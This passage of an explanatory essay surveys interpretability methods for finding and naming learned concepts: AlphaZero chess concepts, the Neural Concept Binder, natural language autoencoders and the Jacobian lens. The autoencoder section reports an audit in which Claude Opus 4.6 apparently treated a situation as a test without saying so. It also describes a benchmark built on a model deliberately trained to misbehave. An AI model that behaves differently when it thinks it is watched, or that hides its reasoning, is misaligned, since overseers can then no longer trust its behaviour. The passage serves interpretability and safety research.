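Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They acknowledge that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The description would fit many good chess moves, so it probably wouldn't help another player find the moves in these puzzles. The method produces a direction and a set of positions, but no text.

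The researchers also mapped the concept's links to named concepts. They found a positive link to "space", roughly how much of the board a side controls, which agrees with their reading of the puzzles. These links help interpret the concept but don't define it.

The result on the first of the three tests is therefore mixed. The players' scores suggest they learned something they could apply to new positions, but nobody has shown that they can say what it was. People offered plausible translations of IVNTR's unnamed predicates but seldom checked them. In the chess study, the researchers tested whether people could use the concept, but not whether the description was right. They could have given the description to strong players who hadn't seen the puzzles and checked whether it led them to AlphaZero's moves.

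### Finding concepts first and naming them later

Chess champions can learn from examples that would mean little to most people. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) instead presents a system, NCB, whose concepts people can inspect and correct one at a time. NS-CL started with a list of names and learned a vector for each, whereas NCB groups similar things in unlabelled images and people then work out what each group has in common.

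NCB first trains a network to split an image into objects, and each object's description into several blocks, so that it can redraw the image from them. Ideally, one block holds colour and another holds shape. NCB then groups similar values in each block into numbered clusters, so "A3" means cluster 3 in block A. For a new object, NCB finds the closest stored example in each block and returns that example's cluster number.

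This reduces 2,048 numbers per object to at most 16 codes, with little loss of information. Given 2,000 labelled examples, a simple classifier identified the properties of CLEVR objects with 97.3% accuracy from the codes and 98.9% from the original numbers. With only 20 examples, the codes gave higher accuracy than the original numbers, 88.6% compared with 79.1%.

A person can find out what a code means by looking at examples of it, comparing them with examples of another code, or asking which codes are most similar. The most informative check is to replace one code in an object's description and have NCB redraw the image. If H1 means "blue", switching an object to H1 should turn it blue without changing its shape.

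People can then merge two clusters that both mean "purple", delete a bad one, or add examples of a new concept. The researchers tested such corrections on CLEVR-Sudoku, in which pictures of objects replace the digits and all the objects for one digit share certain properties. A solver has to learn what each digit looks like from a few examples, and a single misread object can make the puzzle unsolvable. With ten examples per digit and no corrections, the solver completed about 50% of the puzzles using NCB's codes, compared with about 61% using a network trained with labelled properties.

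Corrections from simulated people improved the results considerably, especially when there were few examples. GPT-4's corrections also helped with few examples but made the results worse with more, because GPT-4 described objects inconsistently and merged or deleted too much. The simulation shows that accurate corrections help, but not how accurate real people's corrections would be.

The explanations can also be incomplete. The researchers trained a neural classifier on NCB's codes and identified the five codes it relied on most for each class.

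| Actual rule for the class | The five codes, as people read them | Overall interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large grey cube | Grey; grey; grey; red or grey; large | A large grey object |
| Small metal cube | Cube; small; small; small; small | A small cube |
| Large blue sphere | Sphere; blue; blue; small or blue; blue, green or purple | A blue sphere |

Each interpretation leaves out part of the rule, and some codes mix unrelated properties. The person may have misread the codes, or the classifier may have learned a shorter rule that was enough to tell the classes apart. Showing the classifier a large grey sphere would help decide between these explanations for the first class.

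In another experiment, the researchers tested their interpretation of the codes by changing them. They trained the classifier on images in which the colour grey revealed the answer, so it learned to rely on grey. When they set the codes they had labelled "grey" to zero, the classifier did much better on images where grey was no longer a clue. This is good evidence that the label was right, because removing the codes had the effect expected if they represented grey. However, all these tests used CLEVR's simple solids, and the researchers expect the codes to get worse whenever the network splits a picture badly.

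### Translating a language model's activity into text

Large language models also represent information as long lists of numbers, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate these into ordinary language. One model takes an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it. A second model rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and they are trained together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

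The rebuilding step helps catch omissions, because the rebuilt activation will usually be less accurate if the description leaves out something important. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. If both models swapped the words "angry" and "calm", for example, the rebuilt activation would be just as accurate, but the description would be false. Digit addition has the same weakness, since a network could get the sums right while misreading the digits. Starting from copies of a model that already uses words in their normal sense makes such a swap less likely but doesn't rule it out. A description could also include invented details that the second model ignores.

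Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. The researchers corroborated the audit's findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt. They also used a benchmark built around a model deliberately trained to misbehave, so they knew what an investigation should find. AI agents with access to the descriptions did better on this benchmark than agents without them.

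Related tools have problems with noise. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, lists the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, based on an average over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Their improved version gives little weight to the groups of activations that produce poor readings, then filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, it more reliably found the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning. Without such filtering, a person could easily build an explanation around a word unrelated to the model's reasoning.

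Even an accurate translation of a new concept may be vague. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. A translator for AlphaZero would face the same difficulty the researchers had with the bishop move, and people would still need example positions to understand the concept.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these work together, which would give a complete account of a network's learned primitives. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted its focus to work that can help with safety sooner. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what they write. Lindsey argues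 that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. Investigating unwanted behaviour also requires interpretability, because it often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
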